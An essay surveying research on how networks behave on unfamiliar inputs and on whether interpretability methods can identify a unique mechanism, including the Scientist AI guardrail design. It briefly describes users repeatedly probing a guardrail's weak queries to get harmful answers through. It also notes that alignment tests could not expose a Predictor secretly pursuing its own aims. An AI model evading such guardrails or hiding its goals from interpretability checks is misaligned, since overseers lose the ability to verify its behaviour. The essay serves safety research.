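The expected loss gives no weight to inputs outside the support of the training distribution, so a network can give any answer there and still be loss-optimal. Its answer depends on its mechanism, and therefore on the inductive bias that led training to that mechanism. On inputs that are possible but rare, the loss favours the right answer only weakly.

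### Outside the support

In the two-bit task, three formulas fit the data equally well. Suppose someone now gives each model a 2, which never occurred in training. Each model still converts its formula's result d into the probability 0.1 + 0.8d, clipped to the range from 0 to 1:

| Formula | Probability at (0, 1) | At (2, 1) | At (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a − b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
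| a + b − 2ab | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder of a + b on division by 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At (2, 1), for example, a + b − 2ab is 3 − 4 = −1, which gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and so a probability of 0. The absolute-value and remainder models agree at (2, 1) but disagree at (2, 0), so agreement on one unfamiliar input is weak evidence of agreement on another. We can't tell from the training data which model is right, because the task never defined labels for inputs containing a 2.

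More data of the same kind would not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with a hidden bit J, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an input X that is either 0 or 1. When X = 0, the label is a fair coin flip whatever J is. When X = 1, the label equals J. If every training example has X = 0, the uncertainty about J stays at log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats even after a billion examples, but a single example with X = 1 removes it.

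If X = 1 occurs with a small probability η, the expected uncertainty about the bit after n examples is 0.693 × (1 − η)ⁿ nats. With η = 0.001, it is 0.627 nats after 100 examples, 0.255 after 1,000 and 0.00003 after 10,000. Learning the bit takes at least roughly 1/η examples, and a much smaller dataset is almost as uninformative as one with no X = 1 examples.

Developers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Young proves that this can mislead in both directions. If training brings every network to the correct Bayesian forecast, they all return 0.5 for X = 1, just as they would for a coin known to be fair, so their agreement doesn't show that one more observation would remove the uncertainty.

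If the networks only fit a fixed dataset, their disagreement on unfamiliar inputs can depend mostly on their starting weights. Suppose several linear models each have a weight for a feature that is zero in every training example. Gradient descent never changes that weight, so when the feature is 1, the models' outputs differ by as much as the weight's starting values did. With the same training data, starting values ten times as large produce ten times the disagreement.

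### Prompts that break a rule

In their *Position* paper, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the ordering rule, so no training string begins with it, and the training loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. A model can still obey the counting rule by adding two b's.

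Of the 256 possible eight-letter prompts, 251 cannot begin a legal string. The transformers completed an average of 43.7% of these prompts with equal numbers of the two letters, and the 20 random seeds ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. Reizinger and colleagues call the average much better than chance, which they put at zero because untrained networks scored zero. A model that ends every string immediately would set a higher baseline of 27.5%, since 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter.

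They also trained two other kinds of model with an extra loss term for impossible prompts. One kind learned to finish with one letter too many and followed the counting rule 0% of the time, while the other learned to make the numbers match and succeeded 83% of the time. Their losses on legal strings were 0.0223 and 0.0199, compared with 0.0215 for the ordinary models. Models with nearly equal losses on legal strings can therefore behave in opposite ways on impossible prompts. These two behaviours were trained deliberately, however, so the spread across the 20 ordinary runs is a better guide to how models differ without such training.

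Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the test to six artificial languages and five architectures. Besides transformers, these included the LSTM and its successor xLSTM, which are recurrent networks, and Mamba, which also carries a running state through the text. Four architectures learned the language of a's and b's perfectly on legal prompts:

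| Architecture | Test loss | Counting rule, legal prompts | Counting rule, impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |

The percentages are the best values reached during training, averaged over five seeds, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%. A model that stops immediately scores 27.5%. A simple linear model in the same experiment did this, and Mamba scored only slightly higher. The transformer had the highest loss of the four but followed the rule most often on impossible prompts.

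Whether the transformer or the LSTM did better depended on the language. In a language of nested brackets and parentheses, Mészáros and colleagues started the impossible prompts with a stray closing parenthesis. The transformer still nested the square brackets correctly 98% of the time, against 54% for the LSTM. In a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, the LSTM kept the number of a's even on every impossible prompt, while the transformer did so on only 7%. But the transformer managed only 16% on legal prompts in that language, so unfamiliarity does not explain its failure. Its test loss was 0.039, compared with the LSTM's 0.037, so a small difference in loss can be a poor guide to behavior even on familiar prompts.

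Mészáros and colleagues suggest that transformers extrapolate because they tend to learn simple rules. During training on the a's and b's, their transformer first favoured all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed to strings with equal numbers of each. This fits, since the ordering rule is easier to state, but the tendency doesn't explain why the same architecture often drops the counting rule on impossible prompts.

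### Counting or nesting

Networks with the same architecture can also extrapolate in qualitatively different ways. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. The true strings were properly nested, like (()), and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could label every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by checking whether the numbers were equal. These two rules give different labels for the string )(, which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

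All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On strings like )(, most fell into two groups, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. A small third group labelled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. On familiar strings, this shortcut is right for all the true cases and half the false ones, or 75% overall, so these models must have been doing something else there. Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

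The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Single-layer models never learned nesting. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed, and those with two layers learned nesting more often. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. A general preference for simple rules is therefore not enough to predict which rule a model will learn, because which rule is simpler seems to depend on the architecture.

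### Rare inputs

Many unfamiliar inputs have a small but positive probability, and the exact minimum of the loss does fix a network's answers to them. Real training stops above the minimum. To see how much this matters, take a group of inputs with total probability w, and let δ be the network's average excess loss over all inputs. The excess loss is an average of KL divergences, none of which is negative, so the group's contribution cannot exceed the total:

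w × (average KL divergence in the group) ≤ δ

The average divergence in the group can therefore be as large as δ/w. If δ is 0.001 nats and the group makes up one in 10,000 inputs, δ/w is 10 nats. If each input in the group has one certain correct answer, the KL divergence is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives that answer. A divergence of 10 nats then means q = e^−10, about 0.00005. The network could be almost certain of a wrong answer on every input in the group while its average loss over all inputs was within 0.001 nats of the optimum.

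The overall excess loss would have to be below about 0.00001 nats to guarantee that the network gave these certain truths a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. Ordinary testing might also miss the problem, because a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none from the group.

This calculation gives the worst case that the loss allows. Networks usually do far better than this on rare inputs, because what they learn from common inputs carries over. How well it carries over depends on the mechanism, as it does for inputs outside the support.

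### In-context learning

The same arithmetic applies to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a model that reads "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American" can infer that it should give the next person's nationality. Xie and colleagues proved that when the training text comes from a certain mixture of hidden Markov models, an optimal predictor learns this way, and its most probable answer is the right one if the prompt contains enough examples.

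Reizinger and colleagues proved that a nearly optimal predictor need not have this ability. For any positive ε, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, some predictor has a KL divergence from the training distribution of at most ε but gives the wrong answer the highest probability. They construct one as follows:

1. Copy the training distribution everywhere except after text in the form of a prompt with n examples.
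2. After such a prompt, find the two most probable answers and replace both probabilities with their average.
3. Move a tiny amount of probability from the right answer to the runner-up.

If the two answers had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, each now has about 0.45, with the wrong one slightly higher. The KL divergence at such a prompt is about 0.05 nats. But ordinary text rarely has this form, because a separator must appear at regular intervals throughout, and the probability of such text falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. If each added example halves that probability, text with 20 examples has a probability below one in a million, so the total divergence is less than 0.0000001 nats.

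The altered predictor depends on n, so one that fails with 20 examples may succeed with 30. This dependence matters little because, in the halving example, altering the answers at every prompt length from 20 upwards would only double the added loss.

The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Small transformers learn in context even when their loss is clearly above the minimum, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias. So a low loss does not by itself explain why language models can learn in context.

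### A coin that the prior excludes

A near-optimal network can also do better than the optimal one on unfamiliar inputs. The research note *A Research Question* describes a model trained on sequences from two kinds of coin, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time and one that lands heads one-third of the time. The model is then given a long sequence from a fair coin. Every finite sequence has a positive probability in training, so the optimal forecast is unique, but the probability that 1,000 flips in training contain equal numbers of heads and tails is below 10⁻²⁷.

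The optimal forecast follows Bayes' rule. Each head doubles the odds of the coin that favours heads, and each tail halves them. After 1,000 fair flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 25, so the odds favour one coin by about 30 million to one. The optimal predictor therefore gives heads a probability very close to 2/3 or 1/3. Its expected loss on the next flip is 0.752 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5.

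A network that reported the share of heads so far would forecast about 0.5. On the biased coins it was trained on, its excess loss after 1,000 flips would be only about 0.0005 nats. It would do slightly worse than Bayes' rule on familiar sequences and much better on this unfamiliar one. *A Research Question* leaves open what a trained transformer would do. Good performance on the training distribution doesn't determine the answer, because both mechanisms achieve nearly the same loss there.

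### A target for every query

Bengio and colleagues design Scientist AI's objective to avoid much of this freedom. In ordinary training, the target is defined only where there are data, but the Bayesian posterior that J targets is defined for every query in the family, including queries about events unlike any in the dataset. Generalising from training to deployment is then, in the paper's words, "turned into an optimization question", in which getting closer to the posterior takes more computation rather than more data.

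In the two-bit task, suppose the prior gives each of the three formulas a probability of one-third, and the objective includes queries about 2s. The formulas fit the data equally well, so the posterior also gives each one-third. The probability of label 1 is then (0.9 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6 at (2, 1) and (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7 at (2, 0). Any Predictor that minimises J must return these averages, whatever its mechanism, whereas a network trained only on labels may make confident predictions that follow just one of the formulas.

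The prior now determines what inductive bias otherwise would. If the prior gave the remainder formula 80% and the others 10% each, the two answers would be 0.81 and 0.28, and more data about bits would never change them. Mészáros and colleagues make the same point about impossible prompts, where even an ideal Bayesian learner's answers depend on its prior, however much data it has. They propose a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. If two hypotheses agree on all legal strings and one needs ten more bits, the shorter one stays 1,024 times as probable no matter how many legal strings the learner sees.

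An explicit prior is an improvement because people can examine and debate it, which is much harder with an inductive bias. But whether training makes the Predictor match the posterior in deployment depends on which queries it trains on and how much weight each gets.

#### Coverage

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so training can use only a tiny share of the possible queries. The Predictor's answers to the rest depend on how the network generalises from that share. The original problem therefore remains in a new form, although every query now has a defined right answer.

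Bengio and colleagues address this by assuming that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior tends to zero. Their accuracy claims depend on this convergence, but they don't derive it from J having a unique minimum or give a rate for it. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

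They also expect a single pass through the network to be brittle on unfamiliar inputs. Their design therefore includes an Explainer, a model that proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor then estimates the probabilities of these statements. Averaging over several sets of statements can improve the final answer. This should help most when the intermediate steps are more familiar than the question, as when a new theorem follows from well-known lemmas.

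#### Weight

Suppose the loss on each query is the KL divergence from the posterior, and no query is more than k times as common in deployment as in training. The average divergence in deployment is then at most k times the average in training. With a training average of 0.001 nats and k = 100, it is at most 0.1 nats. If deployment includes a query that has zero probability in training, no finite k exists, so the bound does not apply.

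People who look for the Predictor's mistakes can also make k very large. A user trying to get a harmful answer past the guardrail will keep asking the kinds of questions it handles badly, however rare these were in training. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument.

If safety queries get their required minimum share of the training weight, say 10%, and the overall excess loss is 0.001 nats, the average excess on safety queries is at most 0.01 nats. But if only one in 10,000 of those queries involves a particular hazard, the excess on that hazard could still be 100 nats. The minimum share therefore protects against widespread safety errors much better than against errors about one unusual danger.

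Even on a heavily weighted query, a dangerous error can add little to the loss if the harm is improbable. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 10,000, but the Predictor estimates one in a million either way. The KL divergence between one in 10,000 and one in a million is only 0.0004 nats, so cross-entropy barely penalises the mistake. The guardrail, however, acts on changes in log-odds. The true change is 4.6, but the guardrail would calculate zero and release the answer.

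A loss based on the squared difference in log-odds would give this error a penalty of 21. Both losses have the same unique minimum, so the uniqueness requirement gives no reason to choose one over the other, but they differ greatly in which errors leave the loss close to that minimum.

#### An adequate posterior

Even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be only as informative as the posterior. In Young's example, the posterior probability that J = 1 stays at 0.5 if X = 1 never occurs in the data. This correctly reflects the evidence but doesn't help determine whether J = 1. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become informative only about the aspects of the world that data collection could reveal, so their requirement does not rule this case out. A guardrail can respond to such uncertainty by withholding answers, though this makes the system less useful.

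The fair coin is a more serious case because the posterior is confident and wrong. The prior gave the true coin a probability of zero, and no data can correct that. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the prior to give at least one correct causal model a positive probability. They argue that a prior over all models expressible in language, mathematics or code is broad enough to meet this requirement.

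They also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, which would hold if the laws of physics don't change. For the two-bit task, this requirement would justify applying the same formula to a 2 as to a 0 or a 1, but it wouldn't determine which of the three formulas to apply.

### When knowing the mechanism helps

On inputs within the support of the training distribution, the true probabilities determine what a loss-optimal network will return, so knowing its mechanism doesn't help predict its output. That knowledge can help a great deal on unfamiliar inputs. For example, someone who knows that a model computes a + b − 2ab can work out that it will return −1 at (2, 1). Running the model on (2, 1) is easier, so knowledge of the mechanism is most useful for inputs that nobody can list or try in advance, such as a rare combination of circumstances that makes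 a system misbehave.

The description also has to hold on inputs that training rarely or never showed. On bits, the square of a − b always equals its absolute value, so no test on bits can distinguish a model that squares the difference from one that takes its absolute value. At (0.5, 0), the two models return 0.3 and 0.5. The problem is clearer in the single-layer models that used only the first symbol. An accurate account of how they labelled familiar strings would have given wrong predictions for unfamiliar ones, because a different part of the network determined the output there.

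Li and colleagues tested whether their models' internal activity on familiar strings could predict their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more parentheses have closed than opened, which never happens in a properly nested string. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Attention patterns improved the predictions even when the researchers already knew each model's depth and other settings.

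But the heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than supporting it. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on unfamiliar ones. A feature can therefore reliably predict how a model will generalise without causing it to generalise that way, and a cause established by experiment on familiar inputs may not be a cause on unfamiliar ones.

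In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal features of language models to predict whether the models would answer correctly in tasks such as manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to their role.

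The two results are compatible because the studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted whether particular answers would be correct, and a model that stops computing a variable it needs is likely to answer incorrectly. Li and colleagues predicted which of several rules a whole model would follow, and they could find reliable signs by comparing 270 models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they could measure. The developer of a single large model has no such collection. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

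## Can interpretability tell which mechanism a network uses?

A developer can read every weight and record every activation of a trained network, so they know which of the equally good networks training produced. They may still not know which higher-level description of that network is correct. Nobody can predict a network's behaviour by reading billions of weights, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a shorter algorithm that the network carries out, but several algorithms may fit the same weights. For example, researchers disagreed about Clock and Pizza even though they could all inspect the same published networks.

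### Two ways to search

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and an account of where in the network each of its steps takes place. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability methods into two strategies. The first starts with a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then works out what each piece computes. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that act as its intermediate variables.

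Both strategies are easy to follow on the two-bit task. Leaving aside the randomness in the labels, the right answer is 1 if the bits differ. Suppose a network has four hidden units, computes

relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) + relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. Its activations are:

| Input | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | relu(a − b) | relu(b − a) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
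| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts with circuits deletes units and checks whether the rest still give the network's answers. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which they don't. The first two units alone have a circuit error of zero and compute "a or b, but not both". The last two alone also have a circuit error of zero, but they compute "a without b, or b without a". Altogether, 6 of the 16 possible sets of hidden units make no errors. Some of these sets hardly differ. For example, adding the second unit to the last two lowers the total on input 11 from 0 to −2 without changing the answer. But the first pair and the last pair share no units, and each looks like a complete explanation.

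Someone who starts with an algorithm can test it with interchange interventions. Take the algorithm "a or b, but not both". It has two intermediate variables: whether at least one bit is 1, and whether both are. The hypothesis is that the first hidden unit holds the first variable and the second unit holds the second. To test it:

1. Run the network on one input, say 01.
2. Replace the first unit's activation with its value on another input, say 00. The activation changes from 1 to 0.
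3. Make the same change in the algorithm. "At least one bit is 1" becomes false, so the algorithm's answer becomes 0.
4. Compare the answers. The network's total falls from 2 to 1, so it still answers 1, and the hypothesis fails this test.

The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Of the 32 possible swaps of one variable, the first algorithm agrees with the network on 30, an IIA of 0.94. The second algorithm, tested on the last two units, agrees on 26, an IIA of 0.81. Neither score is perfect because the network uses both algorithms. If we delete the last two units, the first algorithm agrees on all 32.

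Interchange interventions can therefore reject explanations that have a circuit error of zero. Even so, a perfect score on them may not identify a single explanation.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux and colleagues tested this hope on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when two bits differ. They then listed the possible circuits and ran each one as a separate network. For every circuit that made no errors, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that each unit's activation matched the gate's value.

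The researchers found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Two interpretations can differ because a unit with several levels of activation can represent several logic gates. In the example above, relu(a + b) takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as true, but AND if we count only 2 as true.

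For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, not counting any contained in another, and these included mappings for both algorithms. Their search of possible formulas had found 56 algorithms for XOR, so testing only two probably missed others that would also fit.

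The same pattern appeared in other small networks. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

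Training networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Networks with hidden layers of three units learned between one and six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no statistically significant change beyond that. A plausible reason is that a network with more to compute has less spare capacity, so fewer of its units can be interpreted in a second way.

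Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three units each except for the single output unit. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

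These results refute the claim that a perfect score guarantees a unique explanation, since one counterexample is enough. They are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. Language models are much wider than these networks, which should increase the number, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so few cases could show that an explanation is wrong. The totals also include many explanations that differ only in whether they contain an idle unit. The harder problem is that two different algorithms both scored perfectly in the same network, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this to stop at larger scales needs to show why.

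### Maps that can fit anything

In the examples so far, each variable belonged to particular units. Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers use distributed alignment search. This method learns an invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, then converts the result back to activations. Training adjusts the map to make the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the theory does not require this.

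Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
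- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and give each of the algorithm's variables its correct value. After a swap, the map can convert the altered values into activations that make the network return the answer the algorithm requires, so the map carries out the algorithm regardless of how the network works.

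An unrestricted search could therefore align a Scientist AI Predictor perfectly both with an algorithm that only estimates probabilities and with one that gives the same answers while pursuing its own aims, so neither alignment would be evidence of which one the Predictor uses.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. In their first task, a network had to answer yes if the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, algorithms that check the pairs separately fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, they fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first object and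 does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was too simple for it.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four. When the models had random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. These networks do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the proof does not apply.

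Researchers had already found a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable itself. The same problem arises with interchange interventions when the map between activations and variables is flexible, even though these interventions also test the effect of changing an activation.

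### Which maps to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the same matching task to examine what could justify such a restriction.

The natural algorithm for the task checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. Another system could compute only two numbers, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the system computes from all four objects in one step. The system returns D₂ and never uses D₁.

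A simple translation makes this system fit the natural algorithm. Let B₁ equal D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches, although the system never checks the second pair separately. If both pairs match, all four numbers are 1. If we then change B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ at 1, translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0. The system answers no, which is correct when only one pair matches. The swap succeeds because the translation compares D₁ with D₂, which the system never does.

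Geiger and colleagues accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation lets someone control its answers, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People want to know how a system will behave on untested inputs and how further training will change it, and an explanation that depends on a contrived translation is unlikely to help with either. Suppose a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces now sees arrows. If the child really compares two separate judgments, arrows should cause no difficulty once the child can tell up from down. If the child uses some other method that only a complicated translation turns into this algorithm, the algorithm gives no reason to expect success.

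On this view, the right restriction is the one whose explanations carry over to new cases. Sutter and colleagues found some support for such a test. When they trained a map for the mango task on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, so the map had fitted the training examples without capturing anything general about the model.

Linear maps have a reasonable record by this standard. Huang and colleagues used linear methods to locate the variables behind their predictions of language models' errors on unfamiliar inputs, described in the previous section. In Sutter and colleagues' largest Pythia model, the fit of linear maps improved during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Linear identifiability also gives a theoretical argument for linear maps at the last layer, because under the diversity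 condition, a linear map that isolates a variable in one network has a counterpart in any other network with the same output probabilities.

But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, so the test can't confirm that they do. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but they describe small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. A linear search would miss such a variable, and it can also give false positives. Sutter and colleagues found that their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Elsewhere, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule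 for doing so.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues discuss a different reply, that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, if several explanations of a network all let people predict and change its behaviour, people could use whichever is most convenient.

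This works as long as the explanations agree on the cases that matter. The two circuits in the four-unit network agree on all four inputs, but they come apart elsewhere:

| Input (a, b) | First two units | Last two units | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, so the answer is 1 | 0, so the answer is 0 | 1, so the answer is 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0, so the answer is 0 | 2, so the answer is 1 | 2, so the answer is 1 |

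Each circuit gives the wrong answer on one of these inputs, so predicting the network's answers on inputs other than bits requires knowing that it contains both circuits. Under the practical standard, researchers must therefore still choose between explanations, but they can do so by using experiments to test particular predictions.

Many explanations also fail because of what they leave out. An explanation that mentions only the first two units implies that the other two don't matter. We can check this on the input 11, where the network's total is 0. If we copy in the last unit's activation from the input 01, the total rises to 1 and the answer changes, so the last unit does matter.

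*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish valid explanations from deliberately broken ones, using ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The measures included prediction error, sensitivity to inputs, and information content. Only measures based on interventions were reliable, and only if they also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation left out. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not enough to show that an explanation is valid, partly because IIA depends only on the final output, so the system's intermediate variables can still behave differently from the algorithm's.

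The researchers built a new measure, the causal abstraction error, that includes both kinds of intervention. It passed every test, sometimes with as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, the researchers wrote the map between each system and its explanation by hand, so the benchmark doesn't show how the measure would perform with a map chosen by a flexible search, which is the case Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers.

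### Stating the assumptions

Every method for explaining networks relies on assumptions that its own scores don't test. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. For example, a researcher who copies activations between runs and attributes the effect to one pathway assumes that the copy did not also switch on a second, normally inactive pathway. Lin and Liu cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which this kind of assumption failed. Changing activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did changing them along a perpendicular direction.

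Under their proposal, researchers would state whether a paper makes a causal claim, name the method used to establish it, and list the assumptions. They would also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. The proposal's slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that an explanation with a high score is consistent with the network, but other explanations may be too.

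Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Eight treated a score as support for a causal claim without fully separating the two. In a second audit, two people independently classified 30 papers, and neither recorded a dedicated section. This audit is weak evidence about the papers' full contents, because both people worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and they agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

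Stating all the assumptions behind an explanation would let readers see what must be true for it to be the right one, and would give other researchers something specific to test. It would not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network would still have tens of thousands of perfect explanations.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether two networks use the same algorithm. If a small model uses the same algorithm as a large one, for example, they can study the small one instead. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for this that doesn't require a description of the algorithm.

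The test creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour being studied. If two networks share an algorithm, a network's own variants should be no more similar to it than the other network is. Each round makes this comparison once for each network and counts how many times the variant is at least as similar as the other network. If the networks are interchangeable, the variant has a 50% chance of being counted in each comparison, so the average count per round is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the average is 2. The test's score, called congruity, is 1 minus the absolute difference between the average count and 1, so it ranges from 0 for clearly different networks to 1 for interchangeable ones.

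Sun and Toneva first applied the test to networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The measure may reflect degrees of similarity, which would make it useful in disputes like the one over Clock and Pizza, where the answer depends on the level of detail.

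They then compared language models on the task of working out who receives an object. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit for this, while two GPT-2 models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. By this measure, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters does the task the same way as the one with 160 million.

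The method avoids choosing among thousands of interpretations, but it still requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Sun and Toneva used existing descriptions of the circuits to decide which parts of the language models they could alter to create variants. These variants may cover only a small share of the networks that implement the same algorithm. If two networks implemented it in very different ways, the test could wrongly classify them as using different algorithms. The test also measures similarity with linear maps, so it relies on the assumption left unresolved in the previous replies.

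### When recovery is provable

A stronger reply is to find conditions under which only one explanation fits. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) proves such a result for systems in which many low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a few hidden factors. Each factor summarises the neurons that feed into it, and later neurons depend on those summaries.

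Without further conditions, the factors are not unique. For example, one could split a factor in two without changing any neuron's behaviour. Saulus and colleagues rule this out by requiring every factor to have "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor and at least one that depends on only that factor. An anchor's connections directly reveal its factor's connections, because no other factor contributes to them. The pattern of influence between neurons then determines which neurons belong to which factor, leaving only the order of the factors arbitrary.

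The factors' values are less certain. A factor that stores a temperature in Celsius could instead store it in Fahrenheit, or store its cube, if the neurons that depend on it reverse the change. If each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed into it, only its scale and zero point can change. The proof also requires that no neurons share an unmeasured common cause and that at least two neurons feed into each factor.

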